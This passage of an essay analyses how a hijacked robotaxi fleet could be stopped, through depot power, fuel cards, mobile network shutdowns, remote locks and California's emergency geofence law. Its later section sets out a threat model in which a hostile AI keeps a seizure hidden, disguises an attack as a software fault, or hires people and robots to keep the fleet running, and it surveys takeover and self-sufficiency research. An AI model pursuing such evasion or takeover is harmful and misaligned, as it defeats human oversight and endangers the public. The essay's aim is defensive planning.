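A power cut also adds little once the technicians have stopped plugging in cars, because it then only ends the charging sessions already under way. It is most useful while the staff don't yet know what is happening. On the earlier assumptions, the Toland Street depot in San Francisco puts about 1,900 kWh into cars every hour, enough for one car to drive in the city for 250 hours. Some charging sites also have large batteries, which somebody would have to switch off too. A 4-megawatt-hour battery could charge about 70 more cars after the utility had disconnected the site.

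Charging companies can remotely end sessions at public stations and block a customer's account. This stops the fleet without affecting other drivers, provided the intruder has no other way to pay.

Authorities would have to cut power very broadly to stop hijacked private cars from charging, because people charge them at home. California's largest utility, PG&E, deliberately made a cut that broad in October 2019, when it shut off power to more than 700,000 customers to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. Cutting off that many homes to stop some of the cars in their garages would be hard to justify, especially as most of those cars would already have enough charge for a day's driving.

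### Switching off the pumps

Fuel pumps need electricity. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many filling stations around New York had fuel in their tanks but no power to pump it. To stop hijacked trucks this way, authorities would have to cut power across several states, which would hurt everyone living there.

The company that issues a fleet's fuel cards can cancel them at once without affecting anyone else. A terminal that refuels its own trucks can lock its pumps. A truck with full tanks could still drive for about 26 hours, so canceling the cards would mainly limit the fleet from the second day on.

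### The American protocol for shutting down mobile service

After the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, US authorities switched off mobile service in four New York road tunnels in case attackers were planning something similar there. They told neither the phone companies nor the public. The shutdown caused disorder for both government and business, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations* by NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. NSTAC asked for a proper procedure for such shutdowns.

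The government adopted one in March 2006, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. As NSTAC describes it, it works like this:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, somebody the adviser has named, or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides that service should stop.
2. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the phone companies.
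3. The center asks the requester a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary.
4. It confirms to the phone companies in the area that the order is genuine, and they switch off service.
5. A similar process turns service back on.

A wireless network shutdown can cover one tunnel or bridge, or a whole metropolitan area. The copy of DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* that the privacy group EPIC obtained contains only part of the text, and there is no public figure for how long the shutdown steps take.

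Cutting cell service in one tunnel would hardly affect a robotaxi fleet, because the cars would drive out the other end. Authorities would have to cut service across a whole metropolitan area. The San Francisco metropolitan area has about 4.6 million people and 1,200 Waymo cars, so a shutdown there would cut off nearly 4,000 people for every robotaxi.

Shutting down wireless networks could also stop people from calling for help. *Wireless Shutdown Comments*, from the Washington digital rights group CDT, argues that shutdowns endanger the public because people must be able to make emergency calls, and that the vital calls in an emergency go beyond 911. The danger would be greater during a hijacking, since the first reports of a robotaxi driving into a crowd would probably come by phone.

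Authorities may also be tempted to use a shutdown for other purposes. In August 2011 BART, the Bay Area's rail operator, switched off mobile service in several of its San Francisco stations for about three hours to disrupt a protest. BART ran the underground equipment itself, so it didn't need anyone's permission.

### Russia's shutdowns against drones

Russia has shut down mobile internet to counter machines more often than any other country. In May 2025 it cut mobile internet in Moscow around the Victory Day parade, and within weeks shutdowns had spread across much of the country. Na Svyazi, a Russian group that monitors outages, counted about 650 shutdowns in June 2025 and about 2,100 in July. In November the Ulyanovsk region announced that mobile internet near important sites would stay off until the end of the war. Long outages reached central Moscow in March 2026.

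These shutdowns were milder than a complete loss of service because phone calls and home broadband usually kept working, but card payments failed and taxi apps stopped. Top10VPN, a website that reviews privacy software, estimated the cost for 2025 at $11.9 billion. The estimate is rough because it comes from a general formula based on the number of people affected, how long the shutdowns lasted and the size of the digital economy.

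Officials say the shutdowns protect against Ukrainian drones, and they have some basis for this. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, and pilots controlled them through Russian mobile networks. Cutting those networks would have left the pilots unable to control the drones.

Most of the long-range drones that hit Russian refineries fly a planned route using satellite positioning and their own motion sensors. They kept getting through in the summer and fall of 2025 as network shutdowns multiplied. More might have arrived with the network on, but nobody outside the Russian military has the data to check. The public record supports only the narrower claim that a shutdown can stop machines that a person is steering remotely, but does much less to machines that carry their route with them.

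A robotaxi that loses its network connection could stop or keep driving, depending on whether the intruder has replaced its software. Authorities would have to shut down a city's mobile phone network without knowing which would happen.

### The owner's orders travel over the same network

A network shutdown blocks the operator's orders as well as the intruder's. Even an operator that still controlled its servers could no longer call its cars back, and riders would lose the help line.

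Russia has tried to soften its shutdowns by letting phones still reach a list of approved services, including big online shops and government websites. A city could in principle put a fleet operator's stop command on such a list. This would help if the intruder had reached only some of the cars, but an intruder inside the operator's servers could use the same exception to keep controlling the fleet.

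A carrier could suspend only the fleet's lines, as it does for stolen phones. Each connected car has a SIM card, the same kind of chip that links a phone to its carrier. The fleet operator is the customer, so it could presumably request the suspension without a government order. This would cut off thousands of lines instead of millions, and the rest of the city would keep its phone service. The operator could no longer monitor its cars, as in a general shutdown, and a car with changed software might still drive on.

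Before suspending the lines, the operator would want to try its stop command. During a five-minute wait, each car would drive about two kilometers at city speed. Waiting seems reasonable when the cars might still obey, but unwise if an intruder is using those minutes to send new software to the fleet.

### The tractors from Melitopol

Some makers can disable their machines remotely. In a well-known case from 2022, Russian soldiers reportedly took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. The thieves moved some of the machines about 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, then found that they would not start. According to DW, someone had remotely activated the machines' anti-theft devices, and satellite trackers showed where they had gone.

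The story comes mainly from one unnamed source who spoke to CNN. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade publication, says the dealer, Agrotek, disabled the machines, while The Drive (2022) points out that the reports don't identify who did it. DW adds that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and that some experts thought hacking the software could make them run again. Some American farmers already use pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions, which suggests the experts were right to doubt the lock.

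Even taken at face value, the Melitopol case shows a remote lock working under the most favorable conditions, because the thieves had the machines but people who wanted them stopped still controlled the lock. In a fleet seizure, the intruder takes control of the software without physically taking the machines. An intruder who has replaced a car's software can make the car ignore the lock command, and one who has reached the maker's servers can use the lock against the owner.

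### A bus test inside a mountain

The second danger worried Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region. In the summer of 2025 it put two electric buses inside a mountain, where mobile signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access to its bus's battery and power supply control system through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet. Ruter also reported that experts had found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and that the platform's provider had since dealt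 with them.

Nobody has shown that Yutong ever stopped a bus remotely, and the company calls remote intervention technically impossible. The buses have human drivers and, according to OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, nobody can steer them remotely. An intruder with the maker's access could therefore stop Norway's roughly 850 Yutong buses (heise online, *Investigation*) but not drive them into anything.

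Ruter found this bus easy to protect because its systems are only loosely connected and the critical ones have a single route to the outside world. The operator can cut that route, or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure. A robotaxi is already much more integrated than that, because its cameras, computer and motors must work together all the time.

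The obvious way to cut a bus's connection is to remove its SIM card. Nordisk Bil, a Scandinavian motoring site, reports that the cards were removed, but the Guardian's account contradicts this. Without a connection, a bus also loses remote diagnostics and other online services. Somebody has to reach each vehicle to remove its card, so the method is slow for a fleet on the move but suits buses that return to a garage every night.

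Danish and British authorities then looked at their own buses. In Denmark, the Copenhagen transport agency Movia reviewed its risk assessments, including the possibility of remote deactivation, according to City of Copenhagen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). The consulting firm EY then assessed the buses for Movia and found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others. Movia published the result in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. EY's assessment is therefore weak evidence against Ruter's finding, which came from opening up a bus.

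Press reports in January 2026 said security experts had found it "technically possible" to disable Britain's Yutong buses remotely, though there was no evidence that anyone had done so, according to El HuffPost's *Alarma en Reino Unido*. In May the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, told a parliamentary committee that the risk was managed. England's roughly 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of the country's buses, get their updates only in workshops, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Yutong and its British dealer, Pelican, which controls the updates, said the same in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

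If that is accurate, the British arrangement stops an intruder from sending bad software to every bus overnight, but it also stops the maker from sending an emergency fix. This is a good trade for a bus with a driver. The arrangement would be much harder for a robotaxi company, which updates its cars often and has no driver to step in if the software goes wrong. Holding each update for inspection, as Ruter plans, is a compromise. Even a delay of a few hours might let the operator catch an intruder's update before it reached the whole fleet.

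Western makers have similar powers. General Motors says its OnStar service can keep a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed while the brakes and steering still work, and it lets fleet managers block their vehicles, according to OKDiario.

### California's two-minute order

Since July 1, 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has instead let emergency officials issue orders to the company. When an official sends an emergency geofencing message, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to CalMatters.

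An official can issue an order for reasons that include a collision or an obstacle on the road, and must tell the company as soon as practicable when the situation is over, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it. Companies must also respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Waymo took far longer to answer its hotline during the December 2025 blackout.

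The California DMV says a company that breaks the rules may have its permit restricted or suspended (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), a blog post from the law's first weeks, breaks the process into six steps:

1. An official draws up the message.
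2. The message reaches the company.
3. The company's system finds the cars inside the boundary and plans their routes.
4. Orders go out to the cars over the mobile network.
5. The cars drive away.
6. The company confirms that the area is clear.

The law gives the company two minutes from receiving the message to send its order to the fleet, so a car stuck in traffic does not by itself put the company in breach. The post misreads the law when it says that all six steps must finish within 120 seconds and that the jam of July 4, 2026, proved that impossible. It is right, though, that an order can't move a car that is boxed in. It also says that no official had yet sent such a message.

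For a seized fleet, the weak points are steps 3 and 4, which assume that the company still runs its servers and that the cars still obey them. If an intruder controls either, the order has no effect. It might still be useful as a test, because if dozens of cars on open roads drove into an area that their operator had just told them to avoid, officials would learn within minutes that something was seriously wrong.

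The law's override requirement could matter more. As FindLaw reproduces it, the vehicle code requires an override that lets police and firefighters completely immobilize a car or make it move, and companies must train them to use it. Whether this would work on a hijacked car depends on how the company builds it. If the override only sends a request to the driving software, hijacked software could ignore it. A switch that cuts the low-voltage supply, as rescue crews do at crashes, would stop the car whatever software it was running.

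### A city or a whole country

Cutting power, fuel or networks over a wider area disrupts more people, and the added benefit shrinks quickly. Switching off mobile service in one metropolitan area would disconnect every Waymo there. Doing the same nationwide makes sense only if cars are under attack in many cities at once, or if the seized machines are trucks that could drive out of the area. A shutdown also endangers people who need the network in an emergency. When the Australian carrier Optus failed for most of a day in November 2023, about 10 million customers lost service, and the country's regulator later found that more than 2,000 people had been unable to reach the emergency number.

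A national power cut would be even worse, because it would have to last until the fleet's batteries ran down. When Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity in April 2025, trains stopped between stations, traffic lights went dark, and it took until the next morning to restore most of the supply. Under the cautious figures, robotaxis on the streets at the start of such a blackout would take about ten hours to run down. A government would have to leave its whole population without power for that long, when it could instead keep the cars from recharging at a few dozen depots.

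| Measure | Who can do it | How soon it stops the cars | Who else it affects | If the intruder has changed the cars' software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off depot chargers | operator, utility | hours | almost nobody | still works |
| Block charging accounts and fuel cards | charging and card companies | hours for cars, a day or so for diesel trucks | almost nobody | still works, unless the intruder can pay another way |
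| Suspend the fleet's phone lines | operator, phone companies | minutes | riders in the cars | intruder loses contact, cars may drive on |
| Shut down mobile service in a city | state or federal officials, phone companies | minutes once service is off | millions of people | intruder loses contact, cars may drive on |
| Lock the vehicles remotely | maker, operator | minutes | riders in the cars | probably fails |
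| Emergency geofence | officials, through the operator | minutes, and only clears an area | almost nobody | fails |
| Cut power across the country | grid operators | hours | everybody | still works |

The narrow measures at the top of the table are the ones worth preparing, and they are also the cheapest. A city could list every depot in its area, with the number of the electrical circuit that feeds it and the name of someone who can switch it off at any hour. Fleet operators could agree with their phone companies on a way to suspend all of a fleet's lines with one authenticated call, and practice it with a few cars. Neither measure needs a new law, and a false alarm would cost the company a few hours of fares.

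Those two measures also complement each other. Suspending the lines works within minutes, but only on cars with their original software, while cutting power to the chargers works on every car but takes hours. No remote measure can stop self-driving cars with changed software in the first few hours, but the police and a physical stop switch might. California already requires an override, so it would be the natural place to require that the switch not depend on the driving software.

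## Could a hostile AI get round these limits?

Most of these limits depend on people noticing a seizure and then refusing to help. A hostile AI might finish before anybody refuses, or keep the takeover secret so that the usual staff keep plugging in the cars. It might pay strangers to replace workers who walk out, or wait some years until robots do the work. An AI that stayed hidden while automation spread and then used the fleet once would run into almost none of the limits.

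### Acting once

A seized fleet needs no charging during an attack that is over by evening. Much therefore depends on what a single attack could achieve.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks a hostile AI could achieve a lot. Its essay *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that people who seize power seldom need to kill most of those they want to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered.

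But Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next, so the Dutch surrendered largely because of what they expected Germany to do next. A city attacked by its robotaxis could expect nearly all of them to have empty batteries by the next day. The fleet alone would be a weak threat, though it could still do damage as part of a larger attack.

### Staying hidden

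While a seizure stays secret, depots keep charging and repairing the cars as usual, and private owners do the same at home, so none of the limits that depend on people refusing to help apply. But the fleet has to behave normally to stay undetected, so the intruder gains only the option of using it later. Secrecy doesn't extend the running time once open use begins. At best, all the cars start with full batteries, which gives about 11 hours of city driving on the cautious energy-use figures and about 21 on the lowest ones.

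An intruder is also more likely to be discovered the longer it hides. If an operator has a 1% chance of discovering the intrusion on any given day, the intruder has a 74% chance of staying hidden for a month, 40% for three months and under 3% for a year. If the daily chance of discovery is 5%, the chance of staying hidden for a month drops to 21%. Nobody knows the real daily figure, and it would depend on how closely the operator checks what its cars are running.

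*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at hiding their actions, evading oversight and planning independently over long periods, among other things. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so the finding may not hold for long.

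An intruder could also disguise an attack as a software fault, hiding the cause but not the disruption. This is plausible because Baidu had still not publicly explained the Wuhan stoppage five months later. But Baidu suspended its whole service in the city the next day, and Waymo suspended its own within hours of the San Francisco blackout. Operators take cars off the road when they behave abnormally, whatever the cause, and a car that ignored the recall would reveal the intrusion.

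### Hiring people

AI agents already get people to do physical tasks, but there are few documented cases. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude could email staff at a partner firm, Andon Labs, and ask them to restock the shelves. The restocking worked, but the shop lost money. The staff had agreed to the experiment beforehand.

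RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is closer to the scenario because anybody can sign up. AI agents search its listings through a software interface, pick a person and pay once the job is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke. One early offer was $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid the holder to do so.

RentAHuman had far more people looking for work than jobs. In its first days, over 160,000 people had signed up and 81 AI agents were posting jobs, according to the site's figures in Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. A reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that some jobs drew several applicants and still went undone, and that people,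 rather than AI agents, often seemed to be setting the tasks.

Two studies counted the listings:

- Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on February 20. Software had posted 99 of them, though a person may have been behind the software. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applications. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a trivial online task, did it, and was never accepted or paid.
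- YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. Of the 779 that were real tasks, 378 asked for some action in the physical world, and only 72 came from accounts labeled as agents or bots. Two rival markets were almost empty.

The labels may undercount the agents. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that software had posted. Neither study shows how much work people did, because both covered only the listings. According to a second-hand account on Artificial Studio's company blog (2026), an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit disputed the site's claims, based partly on internal data that a researcher had found unprotected. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends repeating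 the February findings on other platforms before generalizing from them.

By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. Profiles are free to create, so this number is a poor measure of how many people would turn up for a job.

A hijacked robotaxi fleet would need few people, but they would have to be reliable. Six people at a time could plug in every Waymo in the San Francisco area. At the $29 an hour that a depot contractor pays, staffing those six places day and night would cost about $4,200 a day. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire whoever it needs, and at these wages it would not have to steal much. But the workers would have to complete about 2,200 charging sessions a day, while the May audit found 378 listings for physical tasks in the whole market, though one listing can seek many workers.

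The larger obstacle is that hired strangers would have to work in a depot that its owner can lock, using chargers that the utility can switch off. A courier may have no idea what a package is for, but someone plugging in 15 Waymos an hour while the news shows Waymos attacking people would probably realise what they were helping to do. A few people might do it anyway, for money, out of conviction or under threat, and a few would be enough. Locking the depot and cutting its power are therefore better safeguards than relying on workers to refuse.

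Hired workers are more useful to an intruder before the seizure becomes public, when odd jobs on robotaxis arouse no suspicion. Gig workers already do some of these jobs, such as closing the cars' doors.

### Robots that service robots

An AI that could wait might not need to recruit anybody. A humanoid robot that can plug in a car is no use if a person has to recharge it every few hours, and two makers have addressed that problem.

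In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video of its humanoid robot Walker S2 changing its own battery. The robot walks to a rack, removes the empty pack from its back and inserts a charged one, which takes about three minutes. It carries two packs, so it stays on during the swap. In January 2026 the American company Boston Dynamics presented a production version of its Atlas humanoid that runs for about four hours. The company says Atlas also swaps its own batteries.

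Both demonstrations come from the robots' makers. They show that a robot can swap a battery, but not how often it fails, and the failure rate matters most for endurance. A robot that runs for two hours per battery makes about 12 swaps a day. If one swap in 100 fails and leaves the robot stuck, it needs rescuing about every eight days. If one in 1,000 fails, it needs rescuing about every 12 weeks. The robot also needs a supply of charged packs, so it still depends on the power grid.

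Some machines in regular service swap batteries or recharge without human help, but only where engineers designed the vehicle and the station for each other. Examples include Nio's battery-swap stations in China, drone docks, and a container terminal in Rotterdam that opened in 2015, where driverless carriers go to an automated station when their batteries run low. People still maintain all of this equipment.

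No robotaxi depot works this way yet.

| Job | Demonstrated | In regular service by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge a drone in a dock | yes | yes |
| Swap the battery of a car built for it | yes | yes, mainly in China |
| Plug in a robotaxi, or charge it by pad | yes | no, people do it |
| Humanoid swaps its own battery | yes, by its makers | little public evidence |
| Change a car's tire | yes, in trials | no, people do it |
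| Repair a high-voltage battery or replace a lidar | no known case | no, people do it |
| Fetch a car with an empty battery | no known case | no, people do it |

### The people behind a spare tire

Replacing the depot's staff is a much smaller task than replacing everybody who makes what the depot uses, and a tire shows why.

Part of the rubber in a car tire comes from trees, mostly in Southeast Asia and West Africa. Smallholders cut the bark by hand every few days and collect the sap, and new trees yield nothing for their first six or seven years. Chemical plants make the rest of the rubber from oil products. Other factories supply soot and silica to toughen the rubber, sulfur to harden it, polyester cord, and steel wire coated with brass so that the rubber sticks to it. A tire plant mixes the rubber, builds up the layers on a drum and bakes the result in a mold. Ships and trucks then carry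 the tire to a warehouse, and a mechanic fits it.

Each of those plants has its own suppliers and repair crews. Battery cells are even harder to make, because they need lithium, graphite, copper and often nickel from several continents, very dry factory rooms, and days or weeks of slow charging and testing before they leave the plant.

An intruder would not need any of this for some time. At the tire life assumed earlier, a fleet of 1,000 cars wears out about 30 tires a day and loses another four to punctures, which is about 12,400 a year. Americans buy more than 300 million tires a year. A large warehouse that stocked the right size could supply the fleet for months, so the main limit would be having people to fit the tires. Parts that only Waymo makes, such as its lidar, would run out sooner.

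| What the AI would have to replace | Roughly how many people | When their absence starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in the San Francisco area's Waymos | 6 at a time | within a day |
| Everything at one depot | about 70 | days to months |
| The industries that make tires, cells and chips | millions | months to years |

### Could AI systems survive without people?

Researchers argue about the bottom row of that table, usually for AI in general and without any fleet in mind.

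RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, started from the hypothesis that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the result in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, and judged that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. It considered diseases a plausible threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

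The team concluded that in every scenario the AI would have to aim at human extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without people afterwards. The last requirement is the closest to the problem of a fleet without its depots. The team gave no date or probability for an AI that meets all four requirements, but Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody will build one, perhaps by accident.

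The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND should have used takeover rather than extinction as its threshold, because an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later. A commenter on the Observatory's essay objected that RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. Both points are fair, but takeover matters more for a seized fleet, because an AI in control of a society could order people to service the machines.

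The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everybody today would probably doom itself, because it runs on electricity and people run the power plants. Cold Takes stresses that AI systems with merely human abilities could come to outnumber people. That is a serious worry about planning and persuasion, but extra copies of a program can't do physical jobs such as plugging in a car.

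Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. Today's systems clearly can't do this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks danger could begin earlier, since an AI might hold power while people still did key physical work under pressure.

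She defended the forecast against Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, in a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a median of 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Their main disagreements are these:

- **Robot bodies.** Cotra suspects that humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor. Lee thinks the bodies are a large part of the problem. A prototype might run for an hour or two per charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.
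- **Unwritten knowledge.** Lee points out that if every chip worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.
- **How many people are left over.** Cotra asked whether thousands of people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee doesn't think so, because small jobs that robots can't do are scattered everywhere, for instance at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra's own guess is that today's AI needs tens of millions.

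Lee concedes, though, that if an AI needed only about a thousand robots, it could get by with ones that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. A city's depots need far fewer than that. If Lee is right, an AI could replace depot workers long before it could replace industry.

The most optimistic estimates of what automated industry could do come from Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes that AI can already do the cognitive work people do, and estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could grow. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and treats robots and chips as goods that the same industries produce. In his model, the fastest-growing mix of industries doubles its output about once a year, or in well under two years when he includes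 construction delays.

Growth would be slower starting from today's economy, because few robots exist. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. He gives no start date and writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

*The industrial explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, followed by autonomous factories and then very small self-copying machines. A reader replied that biology could offer a shortcut, since fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. Cotra also takes a biological route seriously, but nobody has built anything close to it. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are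 not a hard barrier to growth.

Binder answers the objection that some jobs can't be automated by arguing that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. This is a good answer about growth, but it assumes that the workers cooperate. If the remaining task is essential and the people who do it refuse, all production stops. The last workers in a factory that is 95% automated therefore have nearly as much power to halt it as they had before, although there are fewer of them to persuade or threaten.

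The changes in these forecasts would come too late for an AI that seizes a fleet today and needs it next week. Even Binder's economy takes years to grow, and people would have to build and run it for most of that time. An AI that wanted machines to replace those people would have to stay hidden or keep people's trust during those years.

### Which limits will weaken first

Cars' dependence on remote assistance is already weakening, because operators have good reason to reduce how often cars need help. Plugging in will probably be automated next, since it is one repeated movement at a fixed place, several companies sell or promise machines for it, and the savings are easy to calculate. Changing tires comes later, and work on high-voltage batteries or on cars stranded in traffic later still. Industry comes last by a wide margin, even on Cotra's timetable.

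Automated charging would remove the technician who might refuse to charge a hijacked car, but somebody could still turn off the switch that supplies the depot's power. Whether the fleet operator's software can control that switch is a design choice, and it will matter more as depots need fewer technicians. An intruder who reached a fully automated depot through the operator's network could run both the cars and the chargers, with nobody on site to notice.

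Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain behind AI and count how many people it could lose without stopping. For fleets, more specific figures would show the change earlier:

- the share of charging sessions that finish without anybody touching the car
- the number of depot workers per 100 cars, and whether any depot runs overnight with nobody there
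- how many days a humanoid works in a customer's building before a person has to repair it
- how often people who take physical jobs from AI agents finish them
- how long intruders in fleet systems go unnoticed

Operators already know the first two numbers and could report them to regulators. A marketplace like RentAHuman could publish the fourth from its own records.
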